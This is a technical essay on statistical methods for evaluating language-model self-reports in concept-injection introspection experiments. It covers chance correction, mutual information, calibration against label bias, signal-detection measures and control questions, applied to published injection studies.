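The guessing correction has its own problem, which Scott pointed out in 1955. Adding categories that nobody uses raises the score. In the uneven example with r = 0, adding ten concepts that the researcher never injects and the model never names would raise the corrected rate from 0.17 to 0.21. AgreeStat responds that padding the list is malpractice, which no statistic can fix. But a researcher could do it by accident, such as by filling out a multiple-choice list with obscure words.

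Most of these problems disappear if the researcher uses every target equally often. If the model can also give answers that aren't on the list, chance agreement is the share of its answers that are on the list, divided by the number of targets.

### A million guesses at fifteen targets

The formulas so far correct the average hit rate. Repeated trials with the same target also make the hit rate more variable. Researchers encountered this problem decades ago in tests of telepathy.

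Starting in September 1937, the Zenith Radio Company sponsored broadcasts in which a panel in a Chicago studio concentrated on a random sequence of symbols, such as circles and crosses, and listeners mailed in their guesses. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes how the listeners seemed to do remarkably well. In one broadcast, the most popular guess was right for all five symbols. Zenith later put the odds against coincidence at 10 billion billion to one.

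Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who helped run the tests, found that listeners' guesses followed similar patterns every week. When the choice was heads or tails, nearly four fifths of listeners started with heads. They guessed sequences of the form heads, heads, tails, heads, tails almost 30 times as often as five tails in a row. Ten of the 15 sequences in the series happened to be popular ones.

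According to Time's *Radio*, Goodfellow counted 572,873 correct answers, compared with 568,215 expected by chance. If the guesses had been independent, this excess would be about seven to nine standard deviations, depending on the mix of two-option and five-option guesses. But there were only 15 target sequences, and if each had an even chance of being popular, ten or more would be popular about 15% of the time.

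Parapsychologists call this the stacking effect. Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect* illustrates it with three people who all give the same answer to a question with two equally likely targets. If they share a target, they are all right half the time and all wrong the other half. If each has a separate random target, all three are right one time in eight. The average number of hits is 1.5 either way, but extreme results are much more common with a shared target.

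In 1944, T. N. E. Greville published a method of adjusting for the effect. Later researchers found that his method usually gave less significant results than the ordinary analysis, which treats every guess as independent. Psi Encyclopedia now recommends simulation, which is like re-pairing but draws new targets by the original procedure. People who shared a target in the experiment therefore also share one in the simulation.

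### Resampling concepts instead of trials

Like Zenith's audience, a language model that answers the same question hundreds of times favors certain answers, often more strongly than the audience did. If a researcher draws a random concept from the list of ten for each of 100 trials, the model from the worked example, with r = 0, will score about 10 hits, with a standard deviation of 3. If the researcher instead draws one concept and uses it for all 100 trials, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 20. If that concept is "apple", the model will score about 70.

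Using each of the ten concepts for exactly ten trials prevents this. "Apple" is then the target ten times, and its lucky hits offset the low scores on the other concepts. The standard deviation falls to 2.2, less than if each trial had its own random target.

Even with balanced targets, the result may not hold for other concepts. Suppose a model always reads two of the ten concepts and never the other eight, so that r averages 0.2. With 100 trials per concept, a researcher who treats all 1,000 trials as independent will report a standard error of about 0.013. If the ten concepts are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, the real standard error is about 0.13, and more trials with the same ten would not reduce it. Spreading the 1,000 trials over 500 concepts would reduce it to about 0.02.

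A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account if it resamples whole concepts:

1. Group the trials by target, putting all layers, strengths and versions of a concept's vector together.
2. Draw targets at random with replacement until there are as many as in the experiment. Include all the trials for each target drawn, and include them twice if it comes up twice.
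3. Recalculate the hit rate, g and the corrected rate. If "apple" comes up twice, g will rise along with the hit rate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the corrected rates is the confidence interval.

With only about ten concepts, the interval is rough and usually too narrow. To test whether r is above zero, the researcher uses a different shuffle, keeping each concept's answers together as a block and swapping targets between whole blocks.

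Lindsey used 50 different words in the 50 trials at each setting, so the standard error over trials is also the standard error over concepts. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen on 821 concepts with 75 trials each, so the sample size for generalising to other concepts is 821, not the number of trials, 61,575.

### Mutual information

Kappa gives credit only for correct names. Mutual information measures any dependence between answers and targets, including a consistent pattern of mistakes. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the target reduces uncertainty about the answer:

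I = Σ P(t, a) · log₂ [ P(t, a) / (P(t) · P(a)) ]

The sum covers every pair of target t and answer a. P(t, a) is the share of trials with that pair, and the product in the denominator is the share expected if answers were independent of targets. The sum also equals the entropy of all the answers minus the entropy of the answers for each target, averaged over targets.

In the worked example with even targets, the answers have an entropy of 2.27 bits overall and an average of 1.96 bits once the target is known. The mutual information is therefore 0.31 bits. A perfect reader would score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

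A model that always answers "apple" scores zero, even if "apple" is the target on most trials and its hit rate is high, because its answers have no entropy to reduce. A model that always names the concept after the target on the researcher's list scores the full 3.32 bits without a single hit. High mutual information therefore means that someone could work out the target from the answers, even if the model never names it correctly.

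Mutual information also depends on the model's defaults. With r = 0.2 and ten equally common targets, a model that spreads its defaults evenly over the list scores 0.18 bits, and one whose only default is an off-list word scores 0.66. Both read equally often, but the second model's defaults can be distinguished from its readings because they are off the list. Differences in mutual information between models or prompts may therefore reflect different defaults.

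Small samples inflate mutual information. Even if answers are unrelated to targets, the counts in a table never match their expected values perfectly, and the formula treats each mismatch as information. With n trials, k targets and m possible answers, the excess is roughly

(k − 1) · (m − 1) / (2 · n · ln 2)

For ten targets and ten answers, this correction is about 0.12 bits with 500 trials and 0.06 bits with 1,000. The approximation is poor when many cells have expected counts below one. A safer correction is to randomly re-pair the targets and answers many times, compute the mutual information of each resulting table, and subtract the average.

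### Identifying a concept after the injection has stopped

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used mutual information to study identification in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model trained for programming. Their design rules out two simple explanations for a correct answer.

As a language model reads, it stores some of its computations for each token and reuses them at later tokens. The experimenters injected a vector representing a concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a scripted reply. They removed the vector before asking the model which concept they had injected, so any information about the concept had to come from the stored computations.

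The model chose a number from a list of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and "no injection". The experimenters shuffled the list five times and averaged the results. A push towards saying "bread" doesn't directly favour any digit, and shuffling averages out a preference for particular positions. The model needed the list because it couldn't name the concepts unaided. On a forum, the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) says that the model's free answers tended to be generic ones like "apple".

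The experimenters recorded the probability of each digit at layer 62 of 64 instead of sampling answers. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They then dropped "no injection" and rescaled the other nine probabilities to add up to one, so the scores reflect how the model ranks the nine concepts even if it would have answered "no injection". Using exact probabilities avoids most of the small-sample inflation.

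Mutual information was 0.61 bits out of a possible 3.17 when the prompt described the injection accurately and gave no background information. Adding a document arguing that language models can introspect raised it to 1.05 bits. The best of the 24 prompts combined a poetic question about whether anything was "echoing" with a document on the history of human introspection, and it reached 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 24. Two larger models reached at most 0.92 and 1.19 bits.

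With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The experimenters give more detail for the 1.05-bit prompt, including how often the model chose each concept overall, which makes it possible to correct the rates:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen when another concept was injected | Corrected rate |
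|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% | over 99% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% | 94% |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% | 39% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% | −6% |

The corrected rates use the third column as the default rate. This slightly understates the defaults, because on some of those trials the model correctly identified the other concept. "Programming" and "truth" are the model's default answers, which it chose on most trials regardless of which concept was injected. But it chose them so consistently when they were injected that the correction barely lowers their scores. The identification rate for "death" fell from 89% with the best prompt to below its default rate with this one, so which concepts the model can identify depends on the prompt.

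The uncorrected hit rate for this prompt is 30%. Kappa is 0.21, while the nine corrected rates average 0.27. Kappa is calculated as if a ninth of the model's default answers were right by luck. But the model correctly identified the two concepts it most often gave as defaults nearly every time they were the target, which left few trials on which those defaults could be right by luck.

With nine concepts, the standard error of that average is about 0.14. The experimenters made ten versions of each vector, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other concepts. The nine aren't a random sample either, since vgel and colleagues say they chose them from a longer list partly because the model was good at detecting them. They regard their figures as lower bounds because a better list might give higher ones, but a random list could give lower ones.

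### A persisting effect or a recognised one?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that the model's reports are specific to the injected concept, because a general disturbance might make it say "yes" more often but wouldn't make it choose the number next to "truth" on one trial and the one next to "love" on another. They also found that prompts that made the model more sensitive to injections tended to improve identification, with a correlation of .68 across the 24 prompts. They take this as a sign that both tasks may rely on a common ability. But the larger models showed no significant correlation, and the main model identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance.

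Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept survives after the injection stops, but they don't accept that the model recognises it as injected. If the stored computations still contain a trace of "truth", the word "truth" may stand out when the model reads the list, and the model may choose its number for that reason alone. It would then answer correctly without representing that anyone had altered its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree that their experiment can't rule this out.

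A control question could help separate the two explanations. After the same injection, the researcher would show the model the same shuffled list and ask it to pick whichever concept it liked. If its choices carried as much information about the target as its answers to the real question, the persisting effect would be enough to explain the results. If they carried much less, that would suggest the model's answers about the injection depended on something more than the persisting effect. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher would have to check that the two questions had similar defaults.

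## Weighing a single answer against its default probability

A content-reading rate of 0.2 is an average across a model's reports, but whether to believe any one report depends on which concept the model named. If its default answer is "apple", a report of "bread" is much better evidence than a report of "apple".

### How likely one report is to be right

Before the model answers, the probability that concept a is the target is p(a), the share of trials that use it. Bayes' rule updates this probability once the model has named a:

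P(target is a, given answer a) = p(a) · P(answer a, given target a) / P(answer a)

The result is called the posterior. Under the content-or-default model, it becomes

p(a) · [r + (1 − r) · q(a)] / [r · p(a) + (1 − r) · q(a)]

In the balanced ten-concept example from the previous section, every concept starts at 0.10. The two answers change this very differently:

"apple": 0.10 × 0.76 / 0.58 = 0.13

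"bread": 0.10 × 0.22 / 0.04 = 0.55

A right answer can still be a lucky default. The model reads a on r · p(a) of all trials, so the chance that an answer of a came from the content is

r · p(a) / [r · p(a) + (1 − r) · q(a)]

| Answer | Chance that it is right | Chance that it came from content |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 13% | 3% |
| "dog" | 28% | 20% |
| "bread" | 55% | 50% |

The two columns differ because some default answers match the target by chance. Half of the "bread" answers are defaults, and a tenth of those match, which adds five percentage points.

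These figures apply only to an experiment with ten equally common targets. With 821 targets, as in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, "bread" would be the target so rarely that only 1.2% of this model's "bread" answers would come from content, even with the same r and the same defaults. Judging a report outside an experiment therefore requires some idea of how common the reported state is.

A single report also requires a more precise estimate of q than an average does. If "bread" came up twice in 100 default draws, its default rate would be so uncertain that the chance a "bread" answer came from content could be anywhere from 26% to 81%.

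### A well-read concept can still give unreliable reports

The formula assumes that the model reads every concept equally often. If the researcher has measured how often the model gives each answer with and without the matching target, Bayes' rule works without that assumption. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide such figures for nine equally common concepts, and the previous section used them to correct the identification rates. The right-hand column below uses the same figures to work out how often each answer would be right:

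| Concept | Corrected identification rate | Chance that this answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | over 99% | 26% |
| Truth | 94% | 33% |
| Love | 39% | 89% |
| Fear | 10% | 72% |
| Bread | 0% | 11% |
| Death | −6% | 6% |

"Programming" is one of the model's default answers, and trials with other targets outnumber "programming" trials eight to one, so most of its "programming" answers are wrong. The model misses "love" more often than not, but it rarely answers "love" when the target is something else. A "love" answer is therefore more trustworthy than a "programming" answer, even though the model identifies "programming" more often when it is the target. If the model gives any answer other than "programming", then "programming" is almost certainly not the target.

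### Evidence in bits

Pointwise mutual information, which an earlier section used to compare word associations, expresses the strength of this evidence on a single scale:

PMI = log₂ [ P(answer a, given target a) / P(answer a) ]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets also equals the concept's posterior probability divided by its starting probability. In the ten-concept example, the answer "bread" makes the concept of bread 5.5 times as likely, which is 2.46 bits of evidence. The answer "apple" makes the concept of apple 1.31 times as likely, or 0.39 bits.

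In this example, an answer that doesn't match the target has a negative PMI with it. Averaging PMI over all trials gives the mutual information of 0.31 bits from the previous section. "Apple" makes up 58% of the answers but contributes only about 1% of the mutual information.

Researchers should avoid ranking reports by PMI alone when some states are more common than others. A report with a PMI of 3 bits for a state that occurs once in 1,000 trials is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

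### Correcting the model's probabilities

A finished answer is one word, but a researcher with access to the logits can see how likely every other word was on the same trial. Corrections for such probabilities come from work on classification, where a model has to choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Models often prefer one label whatever the review, which researchers call label bias. Most of the corrections take the form

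score(a) = log P(a given the input) − log P(a given no content)

This is PMI again, except that the second term comes from a stand-in for an input with no content. The methods differ mainly in which stand-in they use.

The first widely used version was contextual calibration, from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a few labeled examples followed by the text to classify. To measure the bias, they replaced that text with "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then scored real inputs by division:

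score(a) = P(a given the input) / P(a given "N/A")

With that prompt, the corrected answer is "Positive" only if the model gives it a probability above 61.8%. In practice, they averaged the default probabilities measured with "N/A", an empty string and a marker for missing text as inputs. With eight examples in the prompt, this correction raised the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model they tested from 54% to 82% on film reviews.

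Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, started from a different problem. A model may know the right answer but divide its probability among many ways of wording it, so that a listed option such as "whirlpool bath" loses out to "bathtub", which isn't an option. Their correction, domain-conditional PMI, uses the end of the question as the stand-in:

score(a) = P(a given the whole question) / P(a given its ending)

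After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM". But compared with the ending "because" alone, the full sentence raised the probability of "it was 3 AM" by more, so the correction chose that answer. On one set of science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The same method lowered that model's accuracy on a set of easy school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the right answers were stock phrases. Dividing by an answer's default probability penalizes it for being common, which is a mistake if common answers are more likely to be true. A self-report of a default such as "apple" therefore deserves a heavy discount only if the state it reports is no more common than the others.

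### When "no content" has content

Accuracy after contextual calibration depends on the stand-in. With one example in the prompt, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% on film reviews without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the stand-in, and 79.3% with a string of gibberish.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting with "N/A" left GPT-J, an open model, biased towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. They also found a bias that "N/A" can't reveal. Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". Given random words from a set of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%. Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore uses such words as the stand-in:

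score(a) = P(a given the input) / average P(a given random words from the task)

The method averaged over 20 random texts, each as long as a typical input. It improved the average score across the datasets tested by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3.

Both "N/A" and random words can fail as stand-ins. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) looked at entailment tasks, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. If "N/A" replaces both texts, they match, and the model may take the match as a sign of entailment. The correction would then remove a preference that the stand-in created. On a task that pairs questions with sentences, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9% with contextual calibration and to 65.6% with domain-context calibration, which uses random words.

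Their alternative, batch calibration, uses a batch of real inputs as the reference:

score(a) = log P(a given the input) − log [average P(a) over the batch]

This gave 82.5% on the same task. Over 13 tasks, it raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. About ten unlabeled inputs were enough for good results.

Correcting with "N/A" also worked poorly in later tests on a wider range of models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all. It made label bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions, the kind researchers ask for self-reports.

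In concept injection, the obvious equivalent of "N/A" is a trial where nothing is injected and the model is forced to answer "yes". This baseline misses any effect that injection itself has on the default answers. Averaging over trials with other injected concepts, following the logic of batch calibration, includes that effect in the baseline.

### Dividing by very small numbers

Dividing by a default probability works well when there are two labels, but less well when the model could answer with any word. Suppose that injecting "bread" raises the probability of "bread" from 2.5% to 20%, and happens to raise "zither" from one in ten million to one in 100,000. "Bread" is now 8 times as likely and "zither" 100 times, so division ranks "zither" first, although the model would hardly ever output it.

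Tiny probabilities are also hard to estimate. Holtzman and colleagues tried measuring how likely each answer was with no context and found that the estimates "vary wildly". If an estimate is a tenth of the true value, the score is ten times too high.

In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues mention subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing them. They found that subtraction worked better for open-ended answers, where the model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while division worked better for classification. In the example, subtraction gives "bread" 17.5 percentage points and "zither" about 0.001.

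But subtraction favors words that were already common. If "apple" drifts from 70% to 73% for no particular reason while "cake" rises from 0.1% to 2%, subtraction ranks "apple" higher, although "cake" has become 20 times as likely. For concept reports, it is better to score only the words on the target list and to add a small constant to each default probability before dividing. The researcher should choose the constant before looking at the results, because a larger one favors common words and a smaller one favors rare words.

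### When the average contains real signal

Batch calibration assumes that differences between inputs cancel out in the average, leaving only the bias. This assumption fails when one true state is much more common than the others.

Suppose a model has no bias and chooses between "bread" and "dog". Its log-odds for "bread" (the log of the two words' probability ratio) average +1 when the target is "bread" and −1 when it is "dog", with a standard deviation of 1. It answers correctly 84% of the time for either target. If "bread" is the target on 90% of trials, the batch average is +0.8, and subtracting it lowers the average for "bread" trials to +0.2. Accuracy falls to 58% on those trials and 62% overall. If "bread" were always the target, half of the corrected answers would be "dog".

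*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a similar correction, acknowledges that it and earlier methods assume all labels are equally common, which is often untrue of real data. Researchers who know the true labels can avoid this assumption by measuring bias as Reif and Schwartz did. They averaged the model's probabilities separately for each true label, then averaged those averages. In the example, this gives +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the correction would not change the unbiased model.

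Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, balance the inputs instead. They set aside about 100 questions, with equal numbers for each correct answer, and calculate

score(a) = log P(a given the input) − mean log P(a) over the balanced set

They then apply the correction only to the remaining questions. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, RBCorr raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. Batch calibration reached 85.5% and contextual calibration 70.8%. RBCorr made almost no difference on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the initial bias was smaller. Contextual calibration, however, lowered the same model's accuracy on those questions by 10 to 14 percentage points.

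Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction measured in one situation works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between models or between prompts succeeded, compared with 22% between datasets. A researcher therefore shouldn't borrow a correction from another study, even one that used the same model with a different prompt.

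In an injection experiment, a balanced set is easy to make because the researcher chooses the targets. The researcher can inject every concept equally often, calculate the correction from some of the trials and test it on the rest. When states arise without an injection, nobody knows which trials belong to which state, so researchers can't balance the set.

A researcher could instead try to estimate how common the states are. Medical classifiers face this problem when a disease is more common in a new hospital than in their training data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that finds the disease frequencies that best explain the classifier's outputs for the new patients, then adjusts its predictions to match. The method assumes that each disease produces the same symptoms in both places. Using it on self-reports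 would require assuming that a model gives the same answers when it is thinking about bread on its own as when it has an injected "bread" vector, and there is little reason to expect that.

### Balanced answers can still be empty

A correction that makes all the answers equally common doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied models that give almost every input the same label. They tested five models with 20 pairs of label words, including arbitrary pairs such as "circle" and "square" in place of "positive" and "negative". With eight examples in the prompt, all five models answered "circle" almost every time. Half of the inputs belonged under each label, so their accuracy was still about 50%.

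Guo and Yuan point out that, with two labels, all of these corrections come down to one rule. The model's log-odds for the first label have to exceed some reference value c, and each method chooses c differently. They tried several methods on 45 cases of collapse:

| Reference value from | Cases returned to balance |
|---|---|
| "N/A" and similar inputs | 16 |
| The same input without examples (a form of PMI) | 4 |
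| Random words from the task | 16 |
| The batch average | 45 |

Correcting with the batch average divided the model's answers evenly between the two labels in all 45 cases, but it restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the answers still didn't depend on the input, because the corrected log-odds contained no information about it.

They also found that "N/A" often failed in the most severe cases because the bias measured with such inputs was in the right direction but too small. The correction failed in all 18 cases where the measured bias was less than 55% of the total shift. The rest of the bias appeared only with real inputs.

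### The data-processing limit

There is a mathematical limit on what any correction can achieve. Let T be the target, A the model's finished answer and S any score that the researcher calculates from A without looking at T. The data-processing inequality states that

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; A)

where I is mutual information. The proof is short. Knowing both A and S reveals no more about T than knowing A alone, since S comes from A. Knowing S alone can't reveal more than knowing both.

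In the ten-concept example, the finished answers carry 0.31 bits about the target, and reweighting can't increase that. Of every 100 answers, 58 are "apple", and on average two of those come from content and 56 from the default. The researcher can give all 58 less weight than a "bread" answer, but can't tell which two came from content because all 58 are identical.

This makes a state that matches the default very hard to detect. The model answers "apple" 76% of the time when "apple" is the target, but also 56% of the time when the target is something else. Repeating the trial with the same injected concept helps if the model has a fresh chance to read the concept each time. If the researcher records only whether the model answers "apple", raising the probability of that target from 10% to 90% would take about 50 trials on average, compared with about 13 for "bread". If the model can't read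 the concept at all, more trials won't help.

### What the top answer hides

The finished answer is derived from the model's probabilities, so the same inequality implies that the full probabilities contain at least as much information as the answer, and they may contain much more. If injecting "bread" raises its probability from 2.5% to 10%, the most likely answer may still be "apple", and a researcher who sees only that answer would learn nothing from the trial.

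In *Don't Ask*, where the model rated its states from 0 to 9, the most likely digit was nearly always one of a few values. The paper therefore also calculates an expected rating, the sum of each digit multiplied by its probability. For happiness, the expected rating correlated at .44 with a probe for the same state, read just as the model began to answer, compared with .35 for the most likely digit. For interest, the figures were .39 and .28. The improvement was smaller for focus and negligible for impulsivity.

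In one case Guo and Yuan describe, the finished answers lost most of the information. LLaDA-Instruct, a model that generates text by filling in blanks over several steps, answered "true" 69% to 99% of the time when choosing between "true" and "false". But its probabilities after a single step favored the correct label in 65% to 94% of cases. This was unusual, since the two ways of reading the model's preference usually agreed closely across all their conditions.

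Some information can disappear even before the model computes its final probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and used the logit lens to read the model layer by layer. Information about which concept they had injected was strongest at layers 61 and 62 of 64, then dropped. A researcher who looked only at the output would have underestimated how much of this information the earlier layers carried.

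But information recovered this way is weaker evidence of self-report. If "bread" rises from 2.5% to 10% but the model answers "apple", the researcher has learned about the injection, but the model's report is wrong. The method becomes more like a probe as the researcher looks further back, from the answer to the probabilities to the middle layers. A high score for the right concept may also show only that the vector worked, as in the earlier "lightning" example.

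## Correcting yes-or-no reports for response bias

A model's default distribution on a yes-or-no question is described by one number, how often it says "yes" when there is nothing to report. For "Do you detect an injected thought?", this rate is usually close to zero. But researchers measure it without an injection, and injecting a vector may make "yes" more likely without the model noticing anything, so a low default rate isn't enough to make a "yes" trustworthy. Researchers therefore have to measure the default rate, then estimate how much the injection would change it even if the model noticed nothing.

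### Sensitivity and criterion

The hit rate H is the share of injection trials on which the model says "yes", and the false positive rate F is the share of trials without an injection on which it does. Signal detection theory uses these two rates to measure separately how well a model can distinguish the two kinds of trial and how readily it says "yes". As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from trial to trial but is stronger on average when a signal is present.

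Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of trial apart. A positive c means the model is biased toward "no".

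Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about an injection they had already removed, with and without a document arguing that models can introspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives rates for the base version of Gemma 3 27B. The last two columns follow from the formulas:

| Model | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
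| Qwen, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Gemma, base version | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | −0.07 to −0.02 | 0.2 |

Gemma's base version said "yes" about as often without an injection as with one, so its reports couldn't be used to tell whether there was an injection. Hit rates alone would have made it look as good as Qwen with the document.

The document did more than make Qwen willing to say "yes". If it had only lowered the criterion, the false positive rate would have been about 35% at the hit rate of 39.9%. The rates without the document are so small that rounding affects this estimate, but even the most favorable rounding gives 30%.

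Qwen remained reluctant to say yes even with the document. With the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between the averages, it would have had 86% hits and 14% false positives. This bias affects comparisons between prompts. The most accurate of the 24 prompts asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, after a passage of filler text. Its accuracy was 84%, weighting both kinds of trial equally, compared with 70% for the prompt in the table. But an unbiased model needs a d′ of only 1.99 to reach 84%, so the vague prompt may have improved the criterion without improving the sensitivity.

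Both formulas assume that the evidence varies by the same amount on both kinds of trial. Injection trials mix easy concepts with hard ones, so this assumption is unlikely to be true. At one setting, the instruction-tuned Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". A single d′ averages over these differences between concepts.

The same measures apply to self-reports that don't involve an injection. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) counts a hit when a model predicts that it will refuse a request and then does. Sensitivity dropped substantially for borderline requests, most in GPT-5.2. Some of that drop would occur even with perfect self-knowledge, because models refuse some versions of a borderline request and comply with others.

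### What zero false positives can hide

Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 control trials with Qwen3-235B and 50 with Llama 3.1 405B, and found no false positives. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the false positive rate f is 9.5%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 30 trials is still 5%, so Qwen's true rate could be nearly 10%. The same limit is about 6% for Llama's 50 trials and 3% for the 100 that Lindsey ran. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 trials without a false positive.

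A rate of exactly zero also makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction. For each kind of trial, it adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials. Qwen's best detection rate was 53.9%, for injections at layer 30. With no false positives in 30 clean controls, the correction gives a d′ of 2.2. With none in 300, it would give 3.0 for the same model. If the true false positive rate were 9.5%, d′ would be only 1.4.

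*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem at the top of the scale. Its models had to classify word pairs as imagined or shown, and they correctly identified almost all the imagined pairs. The paper warns that with hit rates near 100%, differences in d′ reflect only differences in false positives. It also describes the four cases with a criterion of exactly 0 as unbiased, but the log-linear correction gives that value to any model with a perfect score on equal numbers of both kinds of trial, whatever its bias.

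Sampling settings can hide false positives as well. Suppose a model must begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and gives "yes" a probability of 25%. Under Lederman and Mahowald's settings, the temperature reduces this to 17%, and top-p sampling then discards "yes" because "no" alone exceeds the 80% limit. The model would answer "no" in every control trial, however many the researchers ran. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probability of "yes" from the logits.

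Neither method gives a rate for other wordings. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a poetic document instead of the one about introspection, Qwen's probability of "yes" without an injection rose to 47%, and injecting a concept lowered it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, so injections made "yes" less likely.

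### Unrelated questions

Trials without an injection measure the default but can't show how an injection changes it. The simplest control is to inject the same concepts and ask about something else. Lindsey did this with questions whose answer is clearly "no". Lederman and Mahowald repeated it with 20 questions and 15,000 injection trials per model. The only clear rise in "yes" answers, apart from the fruit question described earlier, was for "Do snakes have eyelids?", to which Llama said "yes" 11.2% of the time.

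Lederman and Mahowald concluded that injection causes no general bias towards "yes". Their results suggest that it instead made the models less consistent on questions they had answered "yes" to without an injection. Qwen had said that it could remember previous conversations and that a household fire could destroy a diamond. Under injection, it said "yes" to these questions on only 54.0% and 51.5% of trials. Llama's rate of "yes" answers to the diamond question fell to 30.1%. The starting rates are uncertain because each question was asked only once without an injection.

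Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 34 control questions of four kinds. They compared the largest change in the probability of "yes" on each kind with the largest change on the detection question:

| Question | Example | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" | 39.1 |
| Clearly "no" | "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" | under 0.2 |
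| Clearly "yes" | "Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen?" | under 0.2 |
| Matter of opinion | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 |
| Common misconception | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 |

With some prompts, answers to the questions about misconceptions shifted more than answers to the detection question did. Questions that a model answers with complete confidence are therefore a weak control. The detection question is unusual, and the model has rarely encountered it, so it is more like a question about snakes' eyelids than one about breathing underwater.

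### The same question about another model, or a cow

Lederman and Mahowald tried questions much closer to the real one. In the third-person version, the model read a transcript in which a researcher asked another model whether it detected an injected thought. It then judged whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript gave no evidence either way, and the experimenters were injecting concepts into the model doing the judging. At many layers, it said "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself. Lederman and Mahowald took this as a sign of bias and left those layers out of some later experiments.

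They also kept the original setup, including the statement that half of the trials were controls, but changed what the researcher claimed to be doing. With injections at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said "yes" on 16.3% of coherent trials, but always said "no" without an injection.

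These rates can replace F in the formula for d′, because they measure how often an injection produces a "yes" that can't be a correct detection. Qwen's d′ at layer 30 then falls from 2.2 to 1.1 with the cow question and to 0.7 with the question about hands. The comparison is rough because the 53.9% detection rate is an average over several strengths. Still, the correction removes a good part of the apparent sensitivity, but not all of it. Lederman and Mahowald draw a similar conclusion, because at the layers they kept, none of the control questions produced as many "yes" answers as the real one.

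In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that at some early layers the model detected injections in itself much more often than in the other model, and they took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation because the third-person prompt was much longer than the original. When they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long transcript, reports at the early layers became about as rare as in the third-person version.

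Lederman and Mahowald then wrote a short third-person prompt, in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into a second model called Chat. "Yes" answers became far more common than with the long version, though often still less common than when the question was about Qwen. They think the remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident after seeing the effect of wording.

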